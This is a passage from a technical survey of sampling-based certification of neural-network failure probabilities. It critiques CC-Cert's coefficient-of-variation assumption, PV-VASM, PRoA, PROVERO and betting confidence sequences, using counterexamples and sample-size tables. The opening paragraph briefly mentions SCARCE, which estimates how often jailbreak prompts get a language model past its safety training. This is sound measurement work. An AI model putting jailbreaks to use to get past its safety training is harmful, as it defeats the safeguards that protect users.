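*SCARCE* (2026) extends splitting to language models, where the rare event is a successful jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training. It uses learned representations to set the levels, and a supermartingale construction that draws on tests that remain valid whenever sampling stops. It also describes earlier work by Wu and Hilton, who used importance sampling to estimate how often a language model produces a particular rare token. Their method needs a newly tuned sampling distribution for each behaviour, while the zero-failure rule needs no tuning.

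## Can output scores certify failure probabilities too small to observe?

Certifying a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ by counting failures takes tens of billions of samples. The network's scores contain more information than the count. If 6,000 noisy inputs barely move the scores, a changed prediction is probably much rarer than one in 6,000. CC-Cert, which Pautov and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, tries to turn this intuition into a certificate. It only runs the network on samples, without propagating linear bounds, and certifies tolerances of 10⁻¹⁰ from 6,000 runs per input. The soundness of these certificates depends on an assumption that the samples cannot confirm.

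CC-Cert works with any noise one can sample. Pautov and colleagues developed it for image transformations such as rotation and translation. When the noise is a rotation by a random angle, the failure probability p is the probability that the rotation changes the prediction.

### When the scores move too little to change the label

The method uses class probabilities, which are scores rescaled to be positive and add up to 1. Let s₁ and s₂ be the largest and second-largest class probabilities at the original input, and let

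d = (s₁ − s₂)/2.

Let Z be the largest absolute change in any class probability when noise is added to the input. If Z is less than d, the prediction stays the same.

The predicted class starts at s₁ and loses less than d, so its score stays above s₁ − d. Every rival starts at s₂ or lower and gains less than d, so its score stays below s₂ + d. Both limits equal (s₁ + s₂)/2, so the predicted class still has the highest score.

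The converse is false. Suppose the class probabilities move from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.65, 0.20, 0.15). Here d is 0.10 and Z is 0.15, so the condition fails even though the predicted class's lead grows from 0.20 to 0.45. CC-Cert treats this harmless change like a possible failure.

This makes the bound looser but still valid. Every changed prediction has Z ≥ d, so p is at most P(Z ≥ d), and any upper bound on P(Z ≥ d) also bounds p. The bound loosens only slightly when the network is nearly certain at the original input, because the top class probability can't rise much further. Anderson and Sojoudi's method avoids this looseness by using the margin, which grows when the predicted class extends its lead. PRoA uses the same score-change condition as CC-Cert.

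### Turning score changes into a probability

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative random variable W can be large. For any a > 0,

P(W ≥ a) ≤ E[W]/a,

where E[W] is the mean of W. Applied directly to Z, it gives a weak bound. If Z is uniform between 0 and 0.1 and d is 0.2, the bound is 0.05/0.2, or 25%, although Z never reaches d.

The Chernoff–Cramér bound applies Markov's inequality to e^(tZ) instead, for some t > 0 that Pautov and colleagues call the temperature. Since e^(tZ) ≥ e^(td) exactly when Z ≥ d,

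P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td) = E[e^(t(Z − d))].

This holds for every t, so the user can choose the t that gives the smallest bound. In the example, t = 100 lowers the bound from 25% to 0.00045%. The exponential gives less weight to values below d and more weight to values above it.

So far, nothing is uncertain. But the mean on the right-hand side runs over all possible noise, and nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. CC-Cert estimates it from samples:

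1. Draw n = 200 noisy inputs, run the network on them, and compute Z for each.
2. For each of 500 temperatures up to 10⁴, average e^(t(Z − d)) over the 200 samples. Keep the smallest average.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with fresh samples until there are k = 30 results.
4. Take the largest of the 30 results and divide it by 0.9.

If the final number is at most ε, CC-Cert issues a certificate for that tolerance. The last step protects against sample averages that are too low, because the true mean can exceed the final number only if all 30 averages are more than 10% below the true mean.

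Theorem 1 of the paper limits how often that happens. For a fixed temperature, the probability is at most

(1 + 0.01n/C²)^(−k),

where 0.01 is (1 − 0.9)², and C is the coefficient of variation of e^(tZ), meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean. The formula follows from Cantelli's inequality, which says that a random variable with standard deviation s falls a or more below its mean with probability at most s²/(s² + a²). Averaging n samples divides the variance by n, and a is a tenth of the mean, so one average falls short with probability at most 1/(1 + 0.01n/C²). The repeats are independent, which gives the power k.

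The paper assumes that C is close to 1. Each of the 30 averages then falls 10% short with probability at most 1/3, and all 30 do so with probability at most 3⁻³⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the final bound, so if the assumption is right, the same 6,000 samples can support a certificate at 10⁻³ or at 10⁻¹⁰ with the same chance of error.

### The results and what they measure

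On CIFAR-10, with random rotations of up to 10° in either direction, CC-Cert certified 64.6% of the test images at a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ for a network with no special robustness training. In a direct test of these rotations, the network still classified 73.4% of the images correctly, a measure called empirical robust accuracy.

The certified share of images should normally be smaller than the share that passes the empirical test, because the score-change condition rejects some harmless images. In two rows of the results, for combined changes of scale and brightness, the certified share is larger. An image can be certified and still fail the empirical test if its failures are rarer than the tolerance, but when the tolerance is very small, a random search would hardly ever find them. More likely, the two figures came from different images or some certificates were false.

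The choice of temperature explains how 6,000 runs can certify a bound like 10⁻¹⁰. If every sampled Z is below d, each term e^(t(Z − d)) gets smaller as t rises, so the smallest average is always at the highest temperature on the list, 10⁴. At that temperature, a sample whose Z is 0.0024 below d contributes e⁻²⁴, which is less than 10⁻¹⁰. CC-Cert therefore certifies 10⁻¹⁰ whenever Z is at least 0.0024 below d in all 6,000 samples, and a single sample within 0.0017 of d prevents it.

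The test is therefore almost the same as checking that no sample violates the score-change condition. The tolerance it certifies depends mostly on the largest temperature in the list. If the list went up to 10⁵, the same samples would support a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Pautov and colleagues also compare their bound with the Clopper–Pearson limit, which uses only the number of failures. For 6,000 samples without a failure, that limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, however little the scores moved. Reaching 10⁻¹⁰ at the same confidence would take about 30 billion samples without a failure. The Clopper–Pearson limit requires no assumption about the scores, so CC-Cert's apparent five-million-fold reduction in samples is due entirely to its assumption about C.

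### A network that gets a false certificate

Suppose a network is practically certain of its prediction at the original input, so that d is 0.5. Its scores don't change for 9,999 out of 10,000 noisy inputs, and for the remaining one it is equally certain of a wrong class. Z is then 1 with probability 10⁻⁴ and 0 otherwise, and p is 10⁻⁴.

The chance that none of the 6,000 samples fails is 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. In that case every sampled Z is 0, and CC-Cert's result at the highest temperature is e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰/0.9, which is effectively zero. CC-Cert then certifies any tolerance the user might ask for, including 10⁻¹⁰, even though the network fails with probability 10⁻⁴.

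When a sample does fail, the repeat that contains the failure gives a result of at least 14%, even at the best temperature. Dividing by 0.9 raises this to about 16%.

| Quantity for this network | Value |
|---|---|
| True failure probability | 0.01% |
| Clopper–Pearson limit if no sample fails, 95% confidence | 0.05% |
| Exact Chernoff–Cramér bound at the best temperature | 2% |
| CC-Cert if no sample fails (55% of the time) | practically 0 |
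| CC-Cert if at least one sample fails (45% of the time) | at least 16% |

The exact Chernoff–Cramér bound is loose but correct. The error comes from replacing the true mean with the sample average. At high temperatures, the rare inputs with Z = 1 account for almost all of the mean, and most sets of 6,000 samples contain none of them.

The example is consistent with Theorem 1 because C isn't near 1. At high temperatures, C is about 1/√p, which is 100 here. The theorem then bounds the probability that the final number is too low by (1 + 2/10,000)⁻³⁰, or 99.4%, which is valid but useless as a guarantee.

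In this example, C is at most 1 only for temperatures up to about 4.6. If the temperature is fixed at that value in advance, the theorem gives its tiny error chance, but the resulting limit on the failure probability would be about 11%, over 200 times as large as the limit from counting failures.

*Convergence of large deviation estimators* (Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette, 2014) describes this problem for averages of exponentials in general. Estimates of the mean of e^(kX) from a finite sample become unreliable above a threshold value of k, because the largest sampled value of X dominates the sum. The threshold depends on the sample size and the distribution's tail. For a normal distribution, it grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the sample size, so taking a thousand times more samples raises it very little.

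Rohwer and colleagues find that bounded variables cause much less trouble, and Z is bounded because it can't exceed 1. They reason that a large enough sample will fill the variable's whole range, but in the example above, the range extends to 1 and more than half of all sets of 6,000 samples contain only zeros.

### What would justify the assumption

It helps to restate what C near 1 means. Suppose some group of noisy inputs contributes at least half of the mean of e^(tZ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that group must have probability at least

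1/(4(1 + C²)),

which is 1/8 when C = 1. So the assumption implies that no rare group of inputs can dominate the mean, and if it holds, 6,000 samples will contain hundreds of inputs from any group that does. But a certifier of rare failures can't take this for granted, because a rare group of inputs that move the scores a lot is exactly what it is looking for.

The assumption can fail even if Z is normally distributed. In that case, the temperature that minimises the exact bound makes C at least 1 whenever the bound is below about 71%, and about 10¹⁰ when the bound is 10⁻¹⁰. A bound of 10⁻¹⁰ at a temperature low enough to keep C at 1 would require the mean of Z to lie 28 standard deviations below d, compared with 6.8 at the optimal temperature. Theorem 1 can therefore give a strong guarantee for a tiny bound, but only for inputs where the noise changes the scores very little compared with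 d, and only if the user knows that the tail of Z is not unexpectedly heavy.

We can also ask what the theorem guarantees with no assumption beyond the fact that Z lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible C at temperature t is then

(e^(t/2) − e^(−t/2))/2.

This stays below 1 only for t up to 1.76, where the bound can't fall below 41% because d is at most 0.5. Accepting a weaker guarantee to allow a larger C helps a little. With 200 samples, 30 repeats and 95% confidence, the highest usable temperature is about 4.4, and the smallest tolerance that CC-Cert could certify is about 13%. Counting failures in the same samples certifies 0.05%.

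A limit on how fast the scores can change would be a better basis. Suppose the only noise is a rotation by a random angle between −10° and 10°. The 6,000 sampled angles are on average 0.0033° apart, and the largest gap between neighbours is typically about 0.03°. If one could prove that a rotation of 0.015°, half that gap, never changes any class probability by more than the smallest distance between any sample and d, no angle in the range would change the prediction. This would be a worst-case certificate, with p = 0.

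CC-Cert's theorem doesn't establish its certificates for rotation, but they are often true, perhaps because a network's scores usually change smoothly with the angle. The scores in the counterexample jump abruptly, and a real network's scores would do so only if it reacted very sharply to the angle. This argument quickly weakens as the number of perturbation parameters grows. Spread over three dimensions, 6,000 points give only about 18 values per axis, and they can't meaningfully cover the space of independent noise on 784 pixels. Proving a limit on how fast the scores can change also requires analysing the network, which brings back the looseness of the analytic methods.

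### Choosing the temperature from the same samples

Even if C were 1 at every temperature, the guarantee would have a second gap. Theorem 1 covers a temperature fixed in advance, whereas CC-Cert tries 500 and keeps whichever gives the smallest average. Trying more temperatures makes it more likely that one of the averages is too low by chance.

The union bound, the usual remedy, fails here because each repeat chooses its own temperature. For one repeat, it bounds the chance that at least one of 500 averages falls 10% short by 500 × 1/3. This is more than 1, so the bound is uninformative, and raising it to the 30th power doesn't help.

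If all repeats had to share one temperature, the correction would have little effect. An error would then require all 30 averages to fall short at the same temperature. This has probability at most 3⁻³⁰ at each temperature, so the probability that it happens at one or more of the 500 is at most 500 × 3⁻³⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁻¹². Another solution is to choose the temperature using a separate set of samples and never use those samples again.

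### A repair that estimates the coefficient

The clearest published criticism of the assumption comes from a group that includes Mikhail Pautov himself. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) object that methods like CC-Cert treat quantities such as the coefficient of variation as known, although these generally differ between transformations. They warn that this may make the estimates too conservative. The counterexample shows that it can also make them too optimistic, which matters more for a certificate.

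The PV-VASM method certifies models that detect synthetic speech. The first of its three changes is to replace the score-change condition with one on the probability that the model gives to the correct class. There are only two classes, genuine and fake, so the prediction stays correct while this probability is above 1/2. The bound now improves if a disturbance makes the model more confident in the right answer.

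PV-VASM also uses one temperature for all repeats, which closes most of the gap described above, although it leaves out the factor for the number of temperatures tried. Finally, it computes an upper confidence limit for C from the samples with McKay's approximation and uses that limit in Theorem 1. A certificate requires the resulting chance of error to be below a set level, typically 5 × 10⁻⁷. When C is large, Kushnir and colleagues recommend replacing McKay's approximation with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed values.

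This is an improvement when the samples include some extreme values, because the estimated C is then large and the method does not certify. For background noise, the average chance of error was about 0.17, and the method certified only about a third of the recordings at any tolerance up to 1%.

The method can return a bound far below the true failure probability when the samples miss the extreme values altogether. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, except on one disturbed recording in 10,000, where it gives 0. With 20,000 samples, the number used in most of the paper's experiments, the chance of missing all the failures is 13.5%. The estimated C is then zero, and the method returns a bound of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ with a calculated error chance far below 5 × 10⁻⁷. The true failure probability is 10⁻⁴, and the true C is about 100.

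Neither way of estimating C avoids this. McKay's approximation assumes normally distributed data, which e^(tZ) usually is not, and the bootstrap can only resample values that have already occurred. C is also harder to estimate than the mean it is supposed to check, because it depends on the mean of e^(2tZ). Rohwer and colleagues show that the usual error bars for exponential averages like these are valid only up to half the threshold at which the averages themselves become unreliable.

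*The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves a similar result for importance sampling, which also averages quantities that a few rare samples can dominate. A common check is to estimate the variance of the estimate from the same data and stop sampling when it is small. The paper shows that, with high probability, this check passes by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, whatever the problem. It can therefore pass long before the estimate is accurate.

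PV-VASM's main results show the effect. For a filter that removes high frequencies, it certified 97.67% of 300 recordings at a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, using 20,000 samples each and with a stated error chance of 10⁻⁶. Without assumptions about the scores, 20,000 passing samples can certify a tolerance of only 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ at that error chance, and certifying 10⁻⁵ would take about 1.4 million. Loosening the tolerance to 1% raises the certified share only to 99%, which suggests that most recordings passed because the model was confident on all their samples.

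The experiments with speech generators show how C rises as failures get rarer. Here the noise comes from the generator, which produces random fake recordings, and p is the probability that the detector accepts one as genuine. For a generator called Silero, the bound on p fell from 50% to 5.8% after Kushnir and colleagues trained the detector further on Silero's output, while the error chance rose from 6.1 × 10⁻²¹ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. With the paper's settings for n and k, this implies that the estimated limit on C rose from about 4 to about 15. After the extra training, only one of the six generators met the paper's requirement for the error chance.

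The authors concede that a high bound may reflect either a weak detector or a loose estimate, and that it can be hard to tell which. Counting the accepted fakes would settle the question. With the 130,000 recordings they used for one generator, Vosk, even Hoeffding's inequality would put the upper limit on p within 0.73 percentage points of the observed rate, with a 10⁻⁶ chance of error. The bound from the scores was 13.5% before the extra training and 6.9% after it, but we can't tell from these figures how many fakes the detector accepted.

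### CC-Cert as a benchmark

Other researchers use CC-Cert to compare networks, which is a less demanding use. He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, prune networks to fit on small devices while trying to keep them robust to natural changes in an image. For face photographs, the change is a smile that a generative model adds with random intensity. For flowers it is a sunrise in the background, and for CIFAR-10 images it is fog.

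They measure the share of 100 test images that CC-Cert certifies at a tolerance of 10⁻³, with 100 samples and 10 repeats per image. Their best result is on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with half of its weights removed. CC-Cert certified 49% of the face images for their version and 7% for a version from which they had simply removed the smallest weights.

He and Chen adopt the assumption that C is about 1, under which the theorem gives an error chance of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, with their settings. Without the assumption, 1,000 samples are too few for their tolerance, because a network that fails on slightly more than one in 1,000 noisy versions of an image passes all 1,000 samples 37% of the time. The zero-failure rule needs 2,995 samples for 95% confidence. In their case, this would take only three times as much computation and require no assumption about the scores.

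The ranking of the networks is more trustworthy than the certificates, because He and Chen tested all the networks in the same way and a difference of 42 percentage points is too large to be explained by the small sample of 100 images. But the ranking reflects how far random changes move each network's scores on 1,000 samples per image, and the 10⁻³ figure adds little information.

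## Can the sample size be decided while sampling?

A certifier that counts failures has to fix the number of samples N in advance, but the best N depends on the unknown failure probability p. Certifying a tolerance of 5% at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ takes 449 samples for a network that never fails and about 18,000 for one that fails on 4% of noisy inputs. The certifier rejects a good network if N is too small and wastes most of its runs if N is too large. Sequential methods use the samples seen so far to decide when to stop, which requires a bound on p that holds at every sample size simultaneously.

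### Why repeated checks break the guarantee

If a network's p is just above 5%, a certificate for a 5% tolerance would be false. At δ = 1%, the exact test issues that certificate if there are no failures in 90 samples, at most one in 130, or at most two in 165. Each of these rules has just under a 1% chance of issuing the false certificate if it is fixed in advance and used alone.

Now suppose the certifier tests after 90 samples, again after 130 if the first test fails, and again after 165 if the second fails. The chance of a false certificate rises from 0.99% after the first test to 1.59% after the second and 2.04% after the third, which is twice the promised error chance. More tests would raise it further.

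Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. The random error in the observed failure rate shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but so does the allowance that a fixed-size test makes for it, so the error doesn't shrink relative to the allowance. The first 1,000 samples are only a tenth of the first 10,000, so the error at 10,000 depends mostly on new samples. Each tenfold increase in the sample is therefore another chance for the error to exceed the allowance.

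Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, simulated 1,000 random walks, which are running totals of random errors. About 25% of them crossed Hoeffding's limit for a 5% error chance before 100,000 steps. They also prove that a walk is certain to cross any limit of this shape eventually, however small δ is. A certifier that kept sampling until the limit was crossed would therefore always certify a network whose p is exactly 5%, which is harmless, but it would also certify one whose p is slightly above 5% with a probability far greater than δ.

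### A limit that holds at every sample size

A confidence sequence gives an interval for p after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − δ all the intervals contain p. The certifier can therefore stop sampling at any point, for any reason. Zhao and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee would not allow this. If the chance that some interval misses p were greater than δ, a rule that stopped at the first miss would return a wrong interval with probability greater than δ.

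The simplest construction uses the union bound. If the certifier allows an error probability of δ/(2n²) at each sample size n, the total error probability over all n is less than δ. In Hoeffding's inequality, this replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2n²/δ). At δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and n = 10,000, the logarithm rises from 23 to 42, so the certifier needs about 80% more samples for a confidence limit of the same width.

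Giving each sample size its own share of δ is wasteful, because the observed rates at 10,000 and 10,001 samples are nearly identical. One can instead group the sample sizes into blocks that each end about 10% higher than they begin, and share δ among the blocks. There are only about 98 blocks up to n = 10,000. The bound then loosens with the logarithm of the number of blocks, which itself grows logarithmically with n.

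The theorem of Zhao and colleagues has this log-log form. For variables that lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the running total ever exceeds its mean by

√(0.6 n ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + bn)

or more is at most 12e^(−1.8b). Covering errors in both directions doubles the 12 to 24, as in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018). Setting 24e^(−1.8b) equal to δ and dividing the total by n gives the half-width of an interval around the observed rate:

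h = √((0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n).

At δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and n = 10,000, the numerator is 17.3, of which the log-log term contributes 2.7. The corresponding numerator in Hoeffding's two-sided inequality for a fixed n is 11.9, so being able to stop at any time requires about 46% more samples for the same width. The log-log term grows very slowly, reaching 3.0 at a million samples.

No method of this kind can avoid the log-log term. Zhao and colleagues prove that for some distributions, a random walk is certain to cross any smooth limit that grows more slowly than √(½ n ln ln n). None of their 1,000 simulated walks crossed their new limit, which suggests that it is somewhat looser than necessary, but not by much. When they halved the limit in a test of whether a mean is positive, the test ran about four times as fast, but its accuracy fell below the required 95%.

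### How PRoA decides when to stop

Zhang and colleagues built PRoA on this interval. It draws a batch of perturbed inputs, runs the network on them, and checks whether each one moves the scores too far (the condition it shares with CC-Cert). Let q be the share of inputs so far that violate the condition. PRoA computes h from the total number of samples and then does one of the following:

- If q + h ≤ ε, it stops and issues a certificate.
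- If q − h > ε, it stops and reports that the network is not probabilistically robust.
- Otherwise it draws another batch, unless it has reached a maximum number of samples, in which case it reports that it cannot decide.

A certificate is statistically sound, but p may still be below ε after a negative report, because some violations do not change the prediction.

The cap is necessary because PRoA would otherwise run for an extremely long time on some images. The number of samples it needs grows as the inverse square of the difference between the violation rate and the tolerance, and if the two are equal, it may never stop.

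With ε = 5% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, an image without any violations passes once h falls to 5 percentage points, which takes about 6,900 samples. A fixed-size Hoeffding test would need 4,605 and the exact test 449. Choosing the sample size during sampling therefore takes only 1.5 times as many samples as fixing it in advance, a much smaller increase than the factor of 10 from using Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact test. PRoA rejects bad images much faster, needing about 80 samples if half of the perturbed inputs violate the condition.

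Checking less often would slightly reduce the number of samples needed. Zhao and colleagues give a version of their limit that has better constants but holds only at sample sizes that grow geometrically. If the sample size grows by 5% between checks, an image with no failures needs about 6,400 samples.

The choice of cap matters more. At 10,000 samples, h is 4.2 percentage points, so PRoA can certify only images with an observed violation rate of 0.8% or less. An exact test with the same samples certifies images with rates up to about 3.7%. PRoA rejects only images with rates above 9.2%, so it leaves those between 0.8% and 9.2% undecided.

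In the running example, where p is 3.125% and the tolerance is 5%, h has to fall to 1.875 percentage points. Even at δ = 10⁻³, PRoA needs about 24,000 samples for this if it counts changed predictions. An exact test with its sample size fixed in advance has a 50% chance of passing with about 1,200 samples and a 90% chance with about 2,200.

### What cap did the experiments use?

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran PRoA on 500 CIFAR-10 images with random changes in brightness and contrast, using δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and a cap of 10,000 samples. It certified 434 images, rejected 52 and left 14 undecided. The gap between 0.8% and 9.2% is wide, but few images fell into it because most are either almost unaffected by the noise or affected often.

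Zhang and colleagues compared PRoA with SRC, a 2021 method by Huang, Hu and colleagues that uses random sampling to find the largest radius at which a network is acceptably robust. They adapted SRC to image transformations. It certified 373 of the same 500 images, rejected 45 and reported 82 as infeasible. PRoA certified 36 images that SRC rejected, and rejected 32 that SRC certified. If both methods had tested the same claim with an error chance of 10⁻¹⁰, they would almost never have contradicted each other. PRoA's stricter definition of a failure may explain why it rejected the 32 images, but not why it certified the 36.

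Zhang and colleagues also report that, at δ = 10⁻³⁰, PRoA certified 77.5% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under random translation for a normally trained network. At this δ, an image with no failures takes about 17,200 samples to certify. With 10,000 samples, h is 6.5 percentage points, so PRoA could not certify any image at a 5% tolerance. They state the 10,000 cap only for the 500-image comparison. Either the cap at δ = 10⁻³⁰ was at least 17,200 or these certificates do not follow from the formula.

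The running times on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, also suggest a larger cap. For a vision transformer (ViT) under changes in brightness and contrast, the time per image averaged 70.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 106.8 seconds. Since times cannot be negative, these figures mean that at least one image took 232 seconds or more, about 3.3 times the average. Images took 9,950 samples on average, so that one probably took at least 33,000.

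### PRoA on large image classifiers

The ImageNet tests used 500 randomly chosen images, four networks with 4 to 87 million parameters, ε = 5% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The second comparison method was the Agresti–Coull interval, an approximate confidence interval for a fixed sample size. The table gives the share of images that each method certified and the average time per image.

| Network and noise | PRoA | Agresti–Coull | SRC |
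|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50, rotation | 54%, 15.8 s | 51%, 12.8 s | 46%, 9.7 s |
| ResNetV2-50, blurring | 17%, 6.7 s | 15%, 14.2 s | 14%, 10.4 s |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness and contrast | 65%, 12.4 s | 55%, 5.6 s | 56%, 6.5 s |
| ViT, brightness and contrast | 34%, 70.7 s | 32%, 36.8 s | 24%, 34.2 s |
| ViT, hue shift | 54%, 45.7 s | 63%, 34.6 s | 53%, 33.3 s |

PRoA had the highest share, or tied for it, in 25 of the 28 combinations of network and noise. It trailed by 9 points on ViT under a hue shift, and by less on ViT under blurring and ResNetV2-50 under translation. For ResNetV2-50, PRoA used an average of 5,820 samples under rotation but only 2,420 under blurring, because the network often fails on most images when they are blurred, and PRoA rejects those images quickly. Under blurring, PRoA was faster than both other methods on all four networks, but in most other cases it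 was slower.

At this tolerance and error chance, the Agresti–Coull allowance is about a third as wide as PRoA's for the same number of samples, so PRoA's lead cannot come from a tighter limit. (The formula printed under that name is Wilson's, which is also approximate.) If both methods count the same samples, Agresti–Coull certifies every image that PRoA certifies. PRoA must therefore have used more samples on the borderline images, or the methods counted different events as failures.

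The Agresti–Coull figures also look unreliable. The certified share for EfficientNet-B0 is exactly 8 points higher than for MobileNetV2 in six of the seven transformations, and 7 points higher in the seventh. The two networks' running times also agree to within a hundredth of a second, although SRC takes noticeably longer on EfficientNet-B0. This suggests one set of figures is not an independent measurement.

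The certificates do not depend on these comparisons. If Zhang and colleagues applied the formula as stated and fixed the error chance in advance, each certificate is sound whatever the cap was. A smaller δ reduced the certified share only modestly, for example from 67.1% at δ = 10⁻⁴ to 63.3% at δ = 10⁻³⁰ for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network under random scaling.

### Testing easy claims first

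*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presented PROVERO, which predates PRoA. PROVERO also adapts the number of samples, but it uses only fixed-size tests. The user chooses a threshold θ and a gap η. PROVERO should answer yes if p is at most θ and no if p is above θ + η, with an error chance of at most δ in each case. There is no guarantee if p is between θ and θ + η. To certify a tolerance of 5%, the user could set θ = 4% and η = 1%.

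Telling 4% from 5% takes many samples, so PROVERO first tries claims that are easier to settle. It alternates between tests that could prove p is well below θ and tests that could prove p is well above θ + η. After each pair, it halves the gap between the two rates that each test must tell apart. It tests 4% against 5% only if all of these fail. It draws fresh samples for each test and divides δ equally among the largest number of tests it could need, about a dozen here. By the union bound, the total chance of error stays below δ.

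With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, PROVERO's first test takes about 1,270 samples and returns yes only if none fails. The second takes about 90 and returns no if more than roughly a quarter fail. The third takes about 17,700 and passes images with observed failure rates up to 2.9%. The final test takes about 112,000. An image with no failures needs fewer than a fifth of the samples PRoA takes, but PROVERO loses this advantage at higher failure rates. At a 2% failure rate, both methods take about 19,000 samples. The running example usually does not pass the early tests, so at δ = 10⁻³ PROVERO needs about 81,000 samples, compared with 24,000 for PRoA.

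PROVERO does worse here because it discards all earlier samples whenever a test is inconclusive. The paper also uses a version of the Chernoff bound that holds only when the excess over the mean is not much larger than the mean, and some of the tests that return no violate this condition. This does not affect the certificates, because a yes result depends on a different form of the bound.

Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO needed 27, 74 and 687 times fewer samples than a direct estimate of p in three settings. But the direct estimate uses far more samples than necessary. In the setting with the 687-fold saving, θ is 0.01%, η is 0.1% and δ is 1%. Direct estimation takes 55 million samples and PROVERO took 80,424 on average, while the zero-failure rule can certify a bound of θ + η = 0.11% with about 4,200.

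PROVERO uses most of its samples in that setting on tests for a high failure rate. Because θ is smaller than η, it skips the tests that could quickly prove a low rate. By its formulas, an image that never fails goes through all the tests for a high rate and then the final test. This takes about 83,000 samples, which matches the reported median of 83,121.

Even so, the experiments show that sampling can handle networks far too large for worst-case verifiers. PROVERO ran on 33 MNIST networks and five ImageNet classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. It returned a yes or no for more than 95% of the MNIST inputs and more than 98% of the ImageNet inputs. The worst-case verifier ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks, and on the MNIST networks it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs at radii above 0.05. ERAN checks a stronger property, so these results compare how often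 the tools reach an answer, not how accurate they are.

Baluta and colleagues also compared the largest radius at which PROVERO could certify a failure rate below 0.1% with the smallest radius at which an attack called PGD found a failure. The correlation between the two radii averaged 0.86 over 25 images per network, so images that resist random noise also tend to resist attacks.

### Betting against the tolerance

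PRoA's limit, like Hoeffding's inequality, is loose when failures are rare. Confidence sequences that take the variance into account avoid most of this looseness. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) builds one from a concentration result by Bentkus. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) constructs two specifically for counting.

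The first uses the union bound with an exact binomial limit, but checks only at sample sizes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The k-th check has an error chance of δ/(k(k + 1)), and these add up to δ. Because the number of checks grows only as log n, they add a log-log term to the bound, which is the optimal rate. The drawback is the wait between checks. At ε = 5% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, an image with no failures narrowly misses certification at 512 samples and isn't certified until 1,024. In experiments, Voráček increased the sample size by 10% between checks instead of doubling it.

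The second construction uses a betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether each noisy input will make the network fail. A winning bet returns 1/0.05 times the stake on a failure and 1/0.95 times the stake on a pass. These odds are fair if p is exactly 5%, so in that case no strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. If the wealth does reach 1/δ, the gambler can reject 5% as the failure probability. The inequality covers the whole game, so the gambler can check after every sample.

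A gambler who always stakes everything on a pass recovers the zero-failure rule. After n passes, the wealth is (1/0.95)ⁿ, which reaches 10¹⁰ at n = 449. But a single failure takes all the money, and the test can never recover. Voráček's gambler spreads the money instead. After H failures in t samples, the gambler stakes the fraction

(H + ½) / (t + 1)

on a failure and the rest on a pass. The stakes are close to the observed rates, which makes the wealth grow almost as fast as possible, and no single result can wipe it out.

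To get an interval for p, the gambler plays this game against every possible value of p, and the certifier keeps the values not yet rejected. The stakes do not depend on the value being tested, so the same sequence of bets works for all of them. The remaining values always form an interval, and a binary search finds its ends. If the whole interval lies below 5%, every value of 5% or more has been rejected, and the certifier can issue the certificate.

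The table compares how many samples each method needs to certify a tolerance of 5% at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ if the observed failure rate stays at the given value. PRoA counts violations of its score condition as failures, but the calculation is the same.

| Observed failure rate | Exact test, size fixed in advance | Voráček, betting | Zhang and colleagues, PRoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 449 | 522 | 6,900 |
| 1% | 860 | 1,080 | 10,800 |
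| 2% | 1,720 | 2,230 | 19,300 |
| 3% | 4,200 | 5,650 | 43,500 |
| 4% | 18,100 | 25,100 | 174,700 |

Betting takes 16% to 39% more samples than the exact test, whose figures assume that the certifier guessed the right N in advance. PRoA needs 7 to 13 times as many samples as betting. With a cap of 10,000 samples, betting can certify observed rates up to about 3.5%, compared with 0.8% for PRoA. PRoA could easily use betting, since only the formula for the interval would have to change.

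For the running example at δ = 10⁻³, betting needs about 2,600 samples instead of PRoA's 24,000. There is little room for further improvement. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a paper on controlling the error rate of language models, gives a lower bound on the average number of samples for any sequential test of this kind. The bound is about 1,600 samples for a test that certifies the running example 99.9% of the time and a network at 5% only 0.1% of the time.

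Voráček tested the methods on randomized smoothing, where the certifier must decide whether the top class's probability under noise is high enough for a given radius. Certifiers usually draw 100,000 samples for every image. The comparison method, by Horváth and colleagues, tries up to four fixed sample sizes, from 100 to 120,000, and gives each a quarter of the allowed error probability. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, it needed 1,976 samples on average, while Voráček's repeated exact limits needed 635 and betting needed 531. At a radius of 2, the figures were 4,623, 2,670 and 2,130. After he retrained the network, the savings from betting were proportionally smaller, with 2,206 samples instead of 4,150 at a radius of 0.5 and 3,932 instead of 4,760 at a radius of 2.

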